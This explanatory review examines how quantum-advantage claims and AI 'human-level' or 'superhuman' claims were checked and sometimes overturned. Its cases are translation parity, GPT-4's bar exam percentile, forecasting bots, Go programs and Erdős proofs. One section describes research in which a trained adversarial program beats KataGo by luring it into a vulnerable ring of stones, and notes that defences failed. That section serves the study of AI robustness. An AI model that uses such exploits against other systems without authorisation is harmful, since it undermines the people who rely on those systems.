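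The quantum computer needed less than two hours. The classical programs that Gharibyan and colleagues tried stopped working at around 700 gates, so they extrapolated that one method would need about 300 million hours, or 34,000 years, for 2,000 gates. IBM's *Quantum Advantage Tracker*, a blog post, gives BlueQubit's extrapolation as 3.2 million years. Gharibyan and colleagues called the advantage "heuristic" because they had no proof that the circuits were hard, and they published the circuits so that others could try to solve them classically.

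By February 2026 new classical methods were solving BlueQubit's circuits in times ranging from a few seconds to about an hour. Kremer and Dupuis (2026), in *Efficient Classical Simulation of Heuristic Peaked Quantum Circuits*, solved the 1,917-gate circuit in 4,059 seconds on one GPU, about 25 billion times faster than the 3.2-million-year figure. They started in the middle of the circuit and worked outwards, absorbing gates from both sides so that the block and its reverse cancelled. Gharibyan and colleagues had considered this attack and found that it failed because the relabelled qubits made the tables grow out of control. Kremer and Dupuis added a step to prevent this. Whenever the tables grew too large, their program tried swapping neighbouring qubits and kept each swap that shrank the tables. The right string then came up in about 110 of 1,000 samples. The GPU was faster than the quantum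 computer and much more accurate.

An answer that is easy to check can also be easy to find. To know the answer, BlueQubit had to build a hidden pattern into the circuit, and the attackers used that pattern. The extrapolation measured only how poorly a few general methods performed on the circuits, not how hard the circuits were. Google's 10,000-year estimate had the same limit.

### A public register

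Much of this exchange took place on the Quantum Advantage Tracker, an open website that several quantum and classical computing organisations launched in late 2025. The tracker's *Benchmarking quantum advantage* treats an advantage as a falsifiable hypothesis and accepts three kinds of candidate. The first kind estimates a physical quantity and must come with rigorous error bars. The second looks for the best solution to a problem in which every proposed solution gives a guaranteed bound on the optimum, so two answers can be compared even if nobody knows the optimum itself. The third, which includes peaked circuits, produces answers that a classical computer can check with little computation.

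Each entry in the Quantum Advantage Tracker's *Advantage trackers* names a circuit that anyone can download and lists the method, result, running time, hardware and institution. Classical and quantum attempts at the same circuit appear side by side. For one 49-qubit peaked circuit, the entries are an IBM quantum run of 633 seconds plus 197 seconds of classical processing, a BlueQubit classical run of 2,400 seconds, and an IBM classical run of 38 seconds. A reader who saw only the first two would conclude that the quantum computer was faster.

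Fixing the circuit prevents a dispute that arose over Sycamore, about rebuttals that simulated easier gates. The Quantum Advantage Tracker applies other standards less strictly. One entry for a 49-qubit physics problem gives an estimate of 0.649 and marks both error bounds as not available, although the rules for that category require them. The people who test the claims are also often competitors. IBM promotes the tracker, enters its own machines and employs Kremer and Dupuis, who beat a result from Quantinuum's hardware. Competitors have a reason to look hard for a better classical method, and anyone can rerun what they find.

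### Quantum Echoes

Google's Quantum Echoes experiment of October 2025 has held up better. It ran on Willow, a newer processor than Sycamore, and measured how a small disturbance spreads. Willow runs a random circuit forwards, disturbs one qubit, runs the circuit backwards, and measures a distant qubit. The two runs would cancel and give exactly 1 if there were no disturbance, but the disturbance makes the result depend on the details of the circuit. Physicists call this quantity an out-of-time-order correlator (OTOC). Google's hardest version, the second-order OTOC, does the forward and backward runs twice.

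The result of Google's Willow experiment is a number, so another good enough quantum computer could check it. Using 65 qubits, Willow took 2.1 hours per circuit. The Frontier supercomputer would need an estimated 3.2 years, more than 13,000 times as long. Google judged accuracy by how closely the results tracked differences between circuits, a measure on which unrelated numbers score about 0.7 and perfect results score infinity. Willow's estimated score for the second-order out-of-time-order correlator (OTOC) was between 2 and 3.

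Google had not initially tested belief propagation, the method that had undercut IBM's and D-Wave's claims. In April 2026 a Google team, Bermejo, Villalong and colleagues, did so in *Tensor Networks with Belief Propagation Cannot Feasibly Simulate Google's Quantum Echoes Experiment*. They found that, with moderate computing resources, the method already failed on two 23-qubit cases. The circuits entangle the qubits so thoroughly that the tables cannot be compressed. This is good evidence against one method, but it comes from people with an interest in the outcome and doesn't show what other methods could do.

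Two papers in November 2026 showed that simpler versions of the problem are easy for classical computers. *A provably efficient classical algorithm for simulating OTOC(1) in 1D*, by Lewis, Mele and colleagues (2026), some of them at Google, proved that a classical computer can efficiently approximate the first-order OTOC for random circuits on a line of qubits. *An efficient classical algorithm for OTOCs in chaotic quantum dynamics*, by Liu, Quek and colleagues (2026), also handled the second-order OTOC on a line, but without a complete proof. Its algorithm tracks a small family of simple states and assumes that long departures from this family nearly cancel out. Numerical tests support the assumption, and at greater circuit depths the algorithm's results scored higher than Willow's.

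Willow's qubits form a two-dimensional grid, and Liu and colleagues expect the same states to dominate there. But on a grid the number of those states grows faster than any polynomial, so their program would no longer be efficient, and they call the status of Google's claim an open problem. Lewis and colleagues also say that their result does not cover Google's claim. Neither paper speeds up the 65-qubit calculation, so neither counts as a challenge on LaRose's scale. They do weaken one reason for believing the claim, that chaotic dynamics are inherently too hard for classical computers to simulate.

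### IBM's three papers of July 2026

On July 30, 2026, IBM and its partners announced three demonstrations of quantum advantage and declared the field "firmly in the quantum advantage era". IBM's *Researchers demonstrate quantum advantage through trusted quantum computation* presents them as three ways to trust a result that no classical computer can check. Some are considerably more convincing than others.

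*Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* (2026), from IBM and the University of Chicago, has the strongest evidence of correctness. The experimenters began with a circuit of Clifford gates, a restricted set that classical computers can simulate efficiently, so they could measure its fidelity directly. They used extra qubits to check for errors and kept only the runs in which none were detected. They then made the circuit hard to simulate by inserting T gates, which are not Clifford gates, only where these would not disturb the checks. The fidelity measured on the easy circuit therefore gives a guaranteed minimum for the hard one. In the revised 64-qubit version, this minimum is 0.349 with 95% confidence, compared with Sycamore's estimated fidelity of 0.002.

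*Resolving Structure in Prethermal Floquet Dynamics with Precision Quantum Computation (2026)*, from the company Qedma and its partners, describes a simulation of a magnet under repeated pulses of energy. The team corrected for noise with two statistical methods. One is unbiased, meaning its errors average out to zero, but it needs more and more runs as the circuit gets longer. On 51 qubits, its results matched reliable classical calculations up to about pulse 11, and it remained practical up to pulse 16. The most interesting oscillations come after that and depend on the other method, which extrapolates. Classical programs gave conflicting results for those later pulses. A partial repeat on a Quantinuum machine gave results consistent with the team's.

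*Observable Estimation in the Absence of Classical Verification* (2026), a paper from the company Algorithmiq, estimates how much a small change to a circuit alters the outcome when the circuit runs forwards and then backwards. With 56 qubits, leading classical methods gave conflicting predictions. Algorithmiq applied the same rule-of-thumb noise correction to what were effectively five quantum computers with different kinds of noise, and got consistent answers. This agreement makes a random fault unlikely, but a bias in the shared correction could affect all five. Algorithmiq also demonstrated a rigorous correction, but its accuracy is limited by the accuracy of its noise model.

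The best-verified result was the first to be overturned. IBM's circuit had 70 qubits in a line and 468 T gates, and the quantum computer produced 2,051 samples in 16.1 minutes. In August 2026, *Classical Simulation and Design Frontiers for IBM's Doped Clifford Sampling Experiment* (Manabe, Gu and Pan) presented a classical simulation that worked through the tensor network along the line of qubits instead of forwards in time. This made the largest table about 256 times smaller than in IBM's estimate, however many T gates the circuit contained. With 256 GPUs, the simulation computed exact probabilities for all the published samples in 37.3 minutes. The paper estimated that producing new samples at the quantum computer's fidelity would take 10.6 minutes.

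The experimenters responded by joining the ends of the line into a ring and posting a new circuit with 64 qubits and 314 T gates. Manabe and colleagues judged it beyond their methods. Three months later Qiu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments*, sampled from it on eight GPUs. They also sampled from an older 70-qubit circuit without T gates, which the experimenters had estimated would take up to 10<sup>25</sup> seconds classically.

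| Circuit | Quantum computer | Eight GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 64 qubits, 314 T gates: time | 870 seconds | 864 seconds |
| 64 qubits, 314 T gates: guaranteed fidelity | 0.349 | 0.908 |
| 70 qubits, no T gates: time | 1,950 seconds | 1,265 seconds |
| 70 qubits, no T gates: cross-entropy score | 0.47 | 1.03 |

Six seconds is a small margin, but the GPUs work independently, so sixteen of them would take about half as long. Surprisingly, the older circuit was easy to simulate because its qubits were so strongly entangled that half of the output bits were as random as fair coin flips. Qiu and colleagues generated those bits at random, then calculated the other half from a table of 2<sup>35</sup> numbers, which fits on two GPUs. At 90 qubits the table would be about a thousand times larger, too large to be practical, so a larger experiment could escape this particular attack.

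The 64-qubit circuit was easier to simulate classically because of its error checks. T gates could go only where they would not affect the checks, and good checks leave few such places early in a circuit. Only one of the 314 T gates is in the first 50 of 73 layers, and late T gates add little to the difficulty of classical simulation. As with the peaked circuits, the feature that made the result trustworthy also made the circuit easier to simulate. Qiu and colleagues do not think this trade-off is inevitable. They found counterexamples to its simplest versions, and they specify what a future experiment would have to increase.

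### The count at the end of 2026

The most prominent later claims have had mixed results. D-Wave's claim now counts as challenged, which changes LaRose's totals to two refuted, four weakly refuted, three challenged and two unrefuted.

| Claim | Announced | Classical response | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, random circuit sampling on Willow | December 2024 | A conditional theorem about large noisy circuits | Unrefuted |
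| BlueQubit, peaked circuits | October 2025 | 4,059 seconds, against just under two hours | Refuted |
| Google, Quantum Echoes | October 2025 | Efficient methods for qubits on a line only | Unrefuted |
| IBM and Chicago, 70 qubits with T gates | July 2026 | Probabilities in 37.3 minutes; sampling estimated at 10.6 | Weakly refuted |
| IBM and Chicago, 64 qubits with T gates | After August's rebuttal | 864 seconds, against 870 | Refuted |
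| Qedma; Algorithmiq | July 2026 | Classical methods disagreed at publication | Open |

This section covers only a selection of quantum advantage claims. *The NISQ Trap* (Hagar, 2026) counts more than thirty such announcements since 2018 from four American-listed companies alone, so any overall success rate depends heavily on which ones a person includes.

### Hagar and Aaronson

Amit Hagar, a philosopher of science at Indiana University, argued in July 2026 that every flagship claim of the NISQ era except Quantum Echoes had been overturned within eighteen months. NISQ stands for "noisy intermediate-scale quantum", the usual name for today's machines. Hagar attributes the failures to noise, which limits the machines to short or highly structured circuits that classical programs handle well. In Hagar's view, only fault-tolerant machines, which correct their own errors as they run, could avoid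 this problem.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson replied within days in *NISQ and quantum supremacy did not fail*. He maintained that large sampling experiments had begun to clearly beat any existing classical computer about two years earlier, unless somebody finds a breakthrough algorithm. Simulating deep random circuits of about 100 qubits, like those Google and Quantinuum have run, still seemed "pretty hopeless" to him. He granted that nobody can directly verify the samples either.

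They agree on most of the facts. Hagar accepts that nobody has reproduced the Willow samples, and Aaronson accepts that noisy machines without error correction will lose their advantage as circuits grow. They differ over what counts as a defeat. Under LaRose's definition, only a faster simulation refutes a claim. Hagar counts a claim as fallen if someone has reproduced the result, if someone has shown that it rests on structure a classical computer can exploit, or if a theorem covers circuits of that type. A claim can therefore fall under Hagar's broader test while remaining true as stated. Hagar's leading example is a trapped-ion experiment presented as beyond exact classical simulation. A classical algorithm later reproduced only its easier part, and Hagar writes that the central claim "therefore stands".

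Even under the broad test, a challenge does not always come within eighteen months. Nobody performed Sycamore's full sampling task classically until two years after Google's announcement. The theorem that Hagar cites against random circuit sampling appeared in October 2025, two and a half years after Google's 67- and 70-qubit experiments.

The dispute is mainly about that theorem, which gives a classical algorithm for noisy random circuits. Aaronson objected that the algorithm's running time grows exponentially with circuit depth. Hagar answered in the comments that this applies to an intermediate result. The main theorem uses the fact that noise gradually erases the effect of early layers, so only a limited number of recent layers matter. Its running time is quasi-polynomial, growing somewhat faster than polynomially but far more slowly than exponentially. The theorem depends on an unproved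 assumption about how quickly correlations decay. Aaronson replied that the experiments still show a clear cross-entropy score, so noise has not yet destroyed the computation. Hagar responded that noise can erase the effect of a circuit's early layers while the score stays above zero, and that the score is itself an extrapolation at the largest sizes. Hagar conceded that nobody knows whether the current experiments fall within the algorithm's practical range.

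This concession matters because a theorem about how simulation time grows gives little information about any one size of machine. Suppose that simulating *n* qubits takes *n*<sup>*c* log₂ *n*</sup> steps, which is quasi-polynomial for any constant *c*. For 100 qubits and *c* = 1, a computer doing a billion billion steps per second would finish in a tiny fraction of a second. For *c* = 3, it would need about 230 trillion years. Unless the constants are known and small, the theorem cannot show that a classical computer could have matched Willow in December 2024, so Aaronson has the better case on whether that experiment beat classical computers. The theorem is relevant to a different claim, that noisy machines will increase their lead as they grow, and Hagar and Aaronson hardly disagree about that.

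## Human-level and superhuman claims: who is compared, and how

A quantum advantage claim usually falls because somebody writes a better classical program. People do not improve that fast, so a claim that a machine equals or beats them usually falls because critics repeat the comparison with other people, other conditions or a finer measure, and the same machine does worse. In these cases, the baseline or measure was already weak when the claim was announced.

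### What a human baseline must state

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025), a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities in AI models, lists what a report should include about the people who serve as a baseline. The report should give their number and qualifications, how the testers recruited them and paid or otherwise motivated them, the time and tools they had, and their scores with a margin of error. It should also describe any way in which their test differed from the AI model's, because testers sometimes save money by giving people only some of the questions.

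Much of the reasoning behind this list comes from 2025 work by Wei and colleagues on human baselines. Citing that work, McCaslin and colleagues say that samples are often too small to give a stable estimate, and that developers may report that a model scores above the human average without saying how expert those humans were. They also cite its advice to calculate in advance how many people a test needs.

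Practice varies enormously. *VISTA* (2026), which tests an AI system on interactive games, takes its human scores from three earlier benchmarks.

| Benchmark | People | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | 486 members of the public, ten for each game | No instructions; at most 30 minutes a game |
| GameWorld | Two computer science graduate students, one a novice at the games and one practised | 170 tasks, 100 actions for each |
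| AI GameStore | 106 people from Prolific, a website that recruits study participants | Ten random games each, two minutes a game |

On ARC-AGI-3, the human baseline for each level is a typical number of moves among the first-time players who completed it, so a program that matches it has equalled only the players who succeeded. On GameWorld, *VISTA* uses the novice's results as its baseline, and the novice was a single graduate student.

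Careful testers also choose very different people to compare AI systems with. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems plan and interpret experiments, recruited 24 researchers with direct experience of the problems. It paid them to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field first, and gave them the same time, computing budget and coding assistant as the AI. At least two experts tried each task, and only the best attempt counted. This baseline is demanding, because an AI exactly as good as these experts would beat the better of two on only a third of the tasks.

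The rule for combining people's answers can matter as much as who the people are. If five people each answer 80% of a test's yes-or-no questions correctly and their mistakes are independent, their average score is 80%, but their majority vote is right 94% of the time. People tend to get the same questions wrong, so the gain is usually smaller. SuperGLUE is a set of ten language tasks on which the best programs had passed the human scores by 2023. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, found that one of its tasks averages individual scores while most others use a majority vote.

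Declerck and colleagues found that people and programs had mostly answered different sets of questions. On a task called BoolQ, the programs answered the full test, while the people answered a random 100 questions, about 3% of it. The people scored 89.0%, and the best of the five leading programs scored 92.4%. With only 100 questions, chance could have moved the human score by six points either way, so this lead is not evidence of superhuman reading. On another task, the people earned an average of $3.60 an hour. The researchers suspect the low pay reduced the human scores but did not test this.

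Some of the official answers were wrong. One BoolQ passage explains that shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the answer key has "true" for the question of whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel. A careful reader who answers "false" loses a point, while a program trained on similar examples may have learned a pattern that leads it to the official answer.

### Chinese-English translation

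In March 2018 Microsoft announced that its software translated Chinese news into English as well as professionals did. Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018), in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, defined parity as the absence of a statistically significant difference between the scores of human and machine translations. They hired bilingual crowd workers, who saw one Chinese sentence and one English translation at a time and rated how accurately the translation conveyed the meaning on a scale from 0 to 100. With at least 1,827 ratings for each set of translations, the best system averaged 69.0 and a professional translation that Microsoft had commissioned averaged 68.5.

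Microsoft's team took more care than most. It repeated the test on different sentences, hid deliberately bad translations among the real ones to catch careless raters, released its data, and limited the claim to news translated from Chinese to English. But the result depended heavily on which human translation the team used as the baseline. The test set's official reference translation scored only 62.1, so the system would have been clearly superhuman by comparison.

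Läubli, Sennrich and Volk suspected that judging single sentences hid a difference between the human and machine translations. *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, published in August 2018, re-tested the same two sets of translations. Professional translators with an average of 13.7 years of experience compared the human and machine versions side by side, sometimes as single sentences and sometimes as whole articles. One group saw the Chinese and judged which version conveyed the meaning better. The other saw only the two translations and judged which was better English.

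| Judged on | Unit | Preferred the human version, leaving out ties | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Sentence | 86 of 189 (46%) | No |
| Meaning | Article | 104 of 178 (58%) | Yes |
| English | Sentence | 106 of 172 (62%) | Yes |
| English | Article | 99 of 143 (69%) | Yes |

In an article about a new app, the human translator called the app "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, while the machine gave it three different names. Any one of these names might seem acceptable in a single sentence, but someone reading the whole article would be confused. The machine translated each sentence separately, so it had no way to keep the name consistent.

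Even the professionals saw no significant difference in meaning when they judged single sentences. The result on meaning therefore changed because they judged whole articles, not because they were more skilled. The professionals preferred the human version's English even in single sentences, but Microsoft had not asked its raters about the quality of the English.

Toral and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, re-examined the same claim at about the same time. Läubli and colleagues cite their work on the need for expert raters and on a flaw in the test set. Some of the "Chinese" articles had been translated from English, so the software was translating them back into their original language. Läubli and colleagues avoided this by using only articles first written in Chinese.

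Microsoft's definition also makes parity easier to claim when the test is weak. If Läubli and colleagues had collected only 50 ratings of whole articles, and 29 of them (the same 58%) had favoured the human version, the difference would not have been statistically significant and the machine would have counted as achieving parity. A sounder test would require researchers to set in advance the largest difference they would count as negligible, and then to show that the true difference is smaller.

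Microsoft's claim still stands by its own definition, and Läubli and colleagues say that their result does not imply an error in Microsoft's. But most people took the title to mean that the software translated news as well as a professional. A fairer comparison refuted that broader claim within five months, with the professional doing better than the same software.

### GPT-4 and the bar exam

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam, the test that licenses American lawyers, with a score around the top 10% of test-takers. GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Exam, with 158 out of 200 on the multiple-choice questions and 140 out of 200 on the essays. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) examined which test-takers GPT-4 had been compared with.

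The exam's administrators publish no percentiles, and OpenAI did not explain how it had found one. The best match Martínez could find was a chart for the Illinois exam of February 2019, which puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile. But most people who take the exam in February failed it the previous July. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeating it. Martínez therefore compared the same score with those of other groups.

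| Compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February test-takers | About 90th percentile | 95th | 69th |
| July test-takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time test-takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The last row follows from the one above it. GPT-4 beat 62% of first-time test-takers, and about 31% of them score below 270, the most common pass mark. GPT-4 therefore beat 31 of every 69 people who passed, or 45%. (Martínez's abstract gives 48%, which is the table value for a score of 300.) These figures are estimates, because Martínez had to assume that scores follow a bell curve and infer its width from pass rates in New York.

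The essay score is less certain than the multiple-choice score. The lawyers who graded GPT-4's essays had no official marking guide and no training as bar examiners, and at first they knew which essays were the model's. They compared its answers with sample good answers from Maryland, but the marks those samples received are unknown. If the lawyers were too generous by nine points, GPT-4's essays would rank below the 5th percentile of people who passed.

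Other checks favoured GPT-4. Martínez ran the multiple-choice section 50 times and got an average of 75.6%, almost exactly the original testers' 75.7%. GPT-4 scored 79.5% with several worked examples in the prompt, compared with 70.9% with only an instruction to answer the question. That difference would move it from the 64th to the 87th percentile of first-time test-takers on this section, so the prompt mattered about as much as the choice of human comparison group.

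The claim that GPT-4 passed the exam still holds, because its score was 28 points above the passing mark. The claim that it ranked in the top 10% is true only when it is compared with a group in which most people had recently failed. That claim has been refuted for test-takers in general, although nobody found a fault in the multiple-choice result and the total score may well be right.

### AI forecasters

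In September 2024 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, released a forecasting bot and called it superhuman. It had tested the bot on questions that had already resolved and compared the bot's forecasts with those people had made before the answers were known. Critics objected that information about the answers could have leaked to the bot.

Such leaks are hard to prevent. Suppose a tester asks a bot in September whether a minister will resign by June, and lets it search only for pages dated before April. A page from March may have been edited since then to mention "the former minister". The bot's language model may also have been trained on later news. People who made their forecasts in March had neither advantage. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that papers have relied on this kind of test to claim that AI beat superforecasters, who are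 people with an unusually accurate record in forecasting tournaments.

Live contests avoid the problem because nobody knows the answers yet. The forecasting site Metaculus compared a team of professional forecasters with a team of the best bots every quarter, using a score on which zero means they did equally well. The professionals led by 11.3 points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 21.8) in the third quarter of 2024, when the Center for AI Safety made its claim, and by 20.0 points (11.4 to 28.6) in the second quarter of 2025. The Center's bot did not have a rematch, but these results are good evidence that top human forecasters would have won one. On LaRose's scale, as extended to comparisons with people, the Center's claim is weakly refuted.

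By late 2026 the contest was much closer. ForecastBench, a live benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses two kinds of questions. Dataset questions ask how published series of numbers, such as share prices or economic statistics, will change. Market questions come from prediction platforms and often concern one-off events. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) reports that superforecasters still ranked first overall in April and led the best AI system by 80.3 to 75.8 on market questions.

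In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One of them, from the company Cassi AI, was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. In a preliminary table covering only dataset questions, 17 AI entries ranked above the superforecasters.

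"Statistically indistinguishable" has the same weakness here as in Microsoft's definition. For Cassi's system, the test of equal accuracy gave a *p*-value of 0.41, meaning that a gap at least as large would arise 41% of the time if the two were equally accurate. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the values were between 0.14 and 0.16. These results are consistent with equal accuracy but don't establish it.

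The human forecasts were also two years old. The Forecasting Research Institute last collected predictions from superforecasters in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would have done on the 2026 questions. It acknowledges that this estimate becomes less reliable over time, and in July it planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to comparing AI systems with past human performance. Good Judgment has an interest in the outcome because it sells superforecasters' predictions. Its objection is still sound, but it does not show whether the estimate is too high or too low.

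Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, found a different problem with the market questions. Entrants are given the current market price, which is a good forecast. By August 11, ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters, human and AI. Of those with enough resolved market questions to judge, 442 had done worse than the price, and none had reliably beaten it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. Someone who copied the price would therefore have done about as well as either, so a ranking between the two is weak evidence of which has better judgement.

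Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a blog post from July, used a different scale and extrapolated from earlier trends. It put the best AI systems at about 31 and top professionals at 36, and projected parity in about six months. Together, this evidence puts the best AI forecasters close to the best human forecasters but does not show that they are ahead.

### Go programs and the worst opponent

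Go programs have been stronger than the best human players since the late 2010s, and nobody has overturned that claim by beating them at ordinary Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) instead trained a program solely to find weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

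The adversarial program beat KataGo without playing Go well. In its most effective attack, it led KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then slowly surrounded the ring. KataGo did not detect the threat until it was too late to save the stones, a mistake that a moderately good human player would not make. The same attack worked on other superhuman programs without further training.

Wang and colleagues report that human experts can also learn the attack and use it without a computer's help to consistently beat superhuman Go programs. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, won 14 of 15 games against a bot running KataGo.

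KataGo's developers trained it on games against the attacker so that it would learn to recognise the trap, but Wang and colleagues found that the underlying weakness remained. In a 2024 follow-up, some of the same researchers tested three kinds of defence, including a different type of neural network. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three.

Whether these programs are superhuman depends on which opponents count. If opponent *i* makes up a share *w<sub>i</sub>* of the games and the program beats that opponent with probability *q<sub>i</sub>*, its average win rate is the sum of all the *w<sub>i</sub>q<sub>i</sub>*, and its worst-case win rate is the smallest *q<sub>i</sub>*. Suppose 999 of 1,000 equally frequent opponents always lose to the program, and the last one knows the attack and wins 97% of the time. The average win rate is 99.9%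 and the worst-case rate is 3%. If 100 of the 1,000 opponents know the attack, the average drops to 90.3%, even though the program has not changed.

The claim that KataGo plays better than people on average, against opponents who play normally, still holds, but people have beaten it, which refutes the stronger claim that no person can. A forecasting question about "superhuman" play should therefore specify whether opponents may study the program beforehand and try to exploit it.

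### One good try and sixteen

A system can also do well on average and still fail unpredictably, even when nobody is trying to make it fail. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured this with 544 simple tasks, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The tasks come in 136 families of four. Within a family, the names, order or layout change, but the skill and difficulty are meant to stay the same.

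The five best of 18 models answered correctly 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then calculated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it tried each of a task's four versions four times. The same five models averaged 86% on this stricter measure, which also widened the gaps between models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 by 6.6 percentage points on single tries and by 29.4 points when all 16 answers had to be right.

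If each try were independent, a model that is right 97% of the time would get all 16 right only 61% of the time (0.97<sup>16</sup>). The real figures are higher because mistakes cluster on particular tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single tries, and four tries at the same task raised its chance of at least one success only to 97.9%, because it nearly always failed the same few tasks. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from tasks that a model failed every time, and the rest from tasks that it sometimes got right.

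Four people also tried one task from each family, without calculators or other tools, and typically took about a minute per task. They were right 90.8% of the time, which is lower than the best models' scores on a single try, even though the choice of tasks favoured the people. Kelly and colleagues kept a family only if at least three of the four had solved its first task, and they wrote tasks that at least one earlier model had got wrong. Before they removed the tasks that people found hard, the human score was 80.3%.

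The 86% can't be compared with a human figure, because the people answered only one version of each task, once. A person with an independent 90.8% chance of success on each attempt would get 16 out of 16 only about 21% of the time. But people's mistakes may cluster too, and nobody has measured how much. The test shows that the best models are not fully reliable at simple tasks, but it gives no reason to think they are less reliable than people.

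Kelly and colleagues also found that people and models struggle with different kinds of tasks, a difference that a single average would hide. In the larger set of tasks they selected from, people did worst on mathematics and procedures (76%) and best on vision (84%). In the final set, the models scored 98% on mathematics and procedures but only 83% on vision.

### Were the claims only early?

A common defence of overturned claims is that later systems soon made them true. Of the four claims here, the one about translation fits this defence best. Machine translation has clearly improved a lot since it gave one app three different names. *REBEAL* (2026), a study of human and machine translations from the annual WMT competition, concludes that human reference translations are no longer the best. This doesn't quite show that machines beat the best translators, because reference translations vary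 in quality. In Microsoft's own test, one human translation scored more than six points below another.

The bar exam claim is very probably true of current models as well. GPT-4 itself reached the 87th percentile of first-time test-takers on the multiple-choice section with better prompting, and models have improved greatly since 2023. To confirm it for the whole exam, trained examiners would have to mark the essays with the official guide, without knowing who wrote them.

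For forecasting, the defence is nearly right. The first AI systems came statistically close to superforecasters on live questions less than two years after the Center for AI Safety's claim. But anyone who relied on the claim in the meantime would have been badly misled, because the best bots were still well behind the professionals in mid-2025. The delay also matters for forecasting questions with deadlines. "Will software translate news as well as professionals by the end of 2018?" should resolve no, even if the answer for 2026 is yes.

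Go does not fit the pattern, because KataGo did not lack general ability. It was already far better than people at ordinary play when Wang and colleagues attacked it. Retraining and new designs made particular attacks harder, but attackers kept finding new ones. Rapid progress is a good reason to expect that a system will soon match average human performance, but a much weaker reason to expect that nobody will be able to beat it.

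## Claims that can be checked directly

A mathematical proof leaves much less to argue about than a score, which may not measure the right thing, or an extrapolation, which may not hold. Anyone with enough skill, or the right software, can check a proof step by step without repeating the search that found it or trusting whoever found it. A correct proof also stays correct as methods and machines improve. But the announcement of a proof usually includes other claims, which critics can still overturn.

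### GPT-5 and the Erdős problems

Paul Erdős posed thousands of mathematical questions in papers and letters. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a website that marks each one as open or solved. In practice, "open" meant roughly that at least one professional mathematician had searched the internet for a published solution and not found one.

In October 2025 the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney entered one of the open problems into ChatGPT, which pointed to a paper that had already solved it. Scientific American recounts that Sawhney and Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, then used ChatGPT to find lost solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11. Sellke described the ten as "listed as open", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, then posted that GPT-5 had "found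 solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", and The Decoder reports that other OpenAI researchers echoed this. According to Fortune (2025), Bloom called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found existing papers that he did not know about. Weil deleted the post.

The papers did solve the problems, but the claim of novelty was wrong. A website listed the problems as open, but calling them "previously unsolved" implies that nobody had published a solution. A single old paper disproves that, just as one fast classical program disproves the claim that no classical computer can keep up. The episode did show that GPT-5 was good at finding obscure papers, which is useful but is not the ability Weil announced.

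Later cases were subtler, because the models wrote their own proofs. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate, posted a language model's proof of Problem 333, believing it was the first Erdős problem that a model had solved by itself and no human had solved before. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper. GPT-5.2 Pro solved Problem 397 in January 2026, but according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), the problem had appeared on a 2012 test for choosing China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Checking a model's proof of a known result cannot show whether the model worked it out afresh or absorbed the old solution in training.

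The claim about Problem 728 has lasted longer. Barreto announced an AI proof on January 4, 2026. A forum user called KoishiChan, who had often found older solutions to problems credited to AI, searched for one and found none. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) adds that one might still exist, because nobody can prove that it does not.

### Tao's list

The mathematician Terence Tao started a public wiki that tracks AI contributions to Erdős problems. It has a separate category for problems where someone found comparable earlier work only after the AI had answered. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counted the entries on September 4, 2026, when the wiki's latest data were from June 30, and gives two slightly different tallies for each category.

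| Category | Human involvement | Comparable earlier work | Tallies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI standalone | Not significant | None found | 57 and 61 |
| AI alongside literature | Not significant | Found afterwards | 24 and 25 |
| AI building on literature | Not significant | Known beforehand | 37 and 38 |
| Human-AI collaboration | Significant | Varies | 116 and 132 |

The first two rows give a rough base rate for how often results that seem new turn out not to be. In about 30% of cases (24 of 81) where an AI worked largely alone and nobody knew of comparable work beforehand, someone later found such work. The true share could be higher, since further searches may move entries from the first row to the second. But "comparable" work is not always a full solution, the categories overlap, and the wiki includes partial, incorrect and unverified results.

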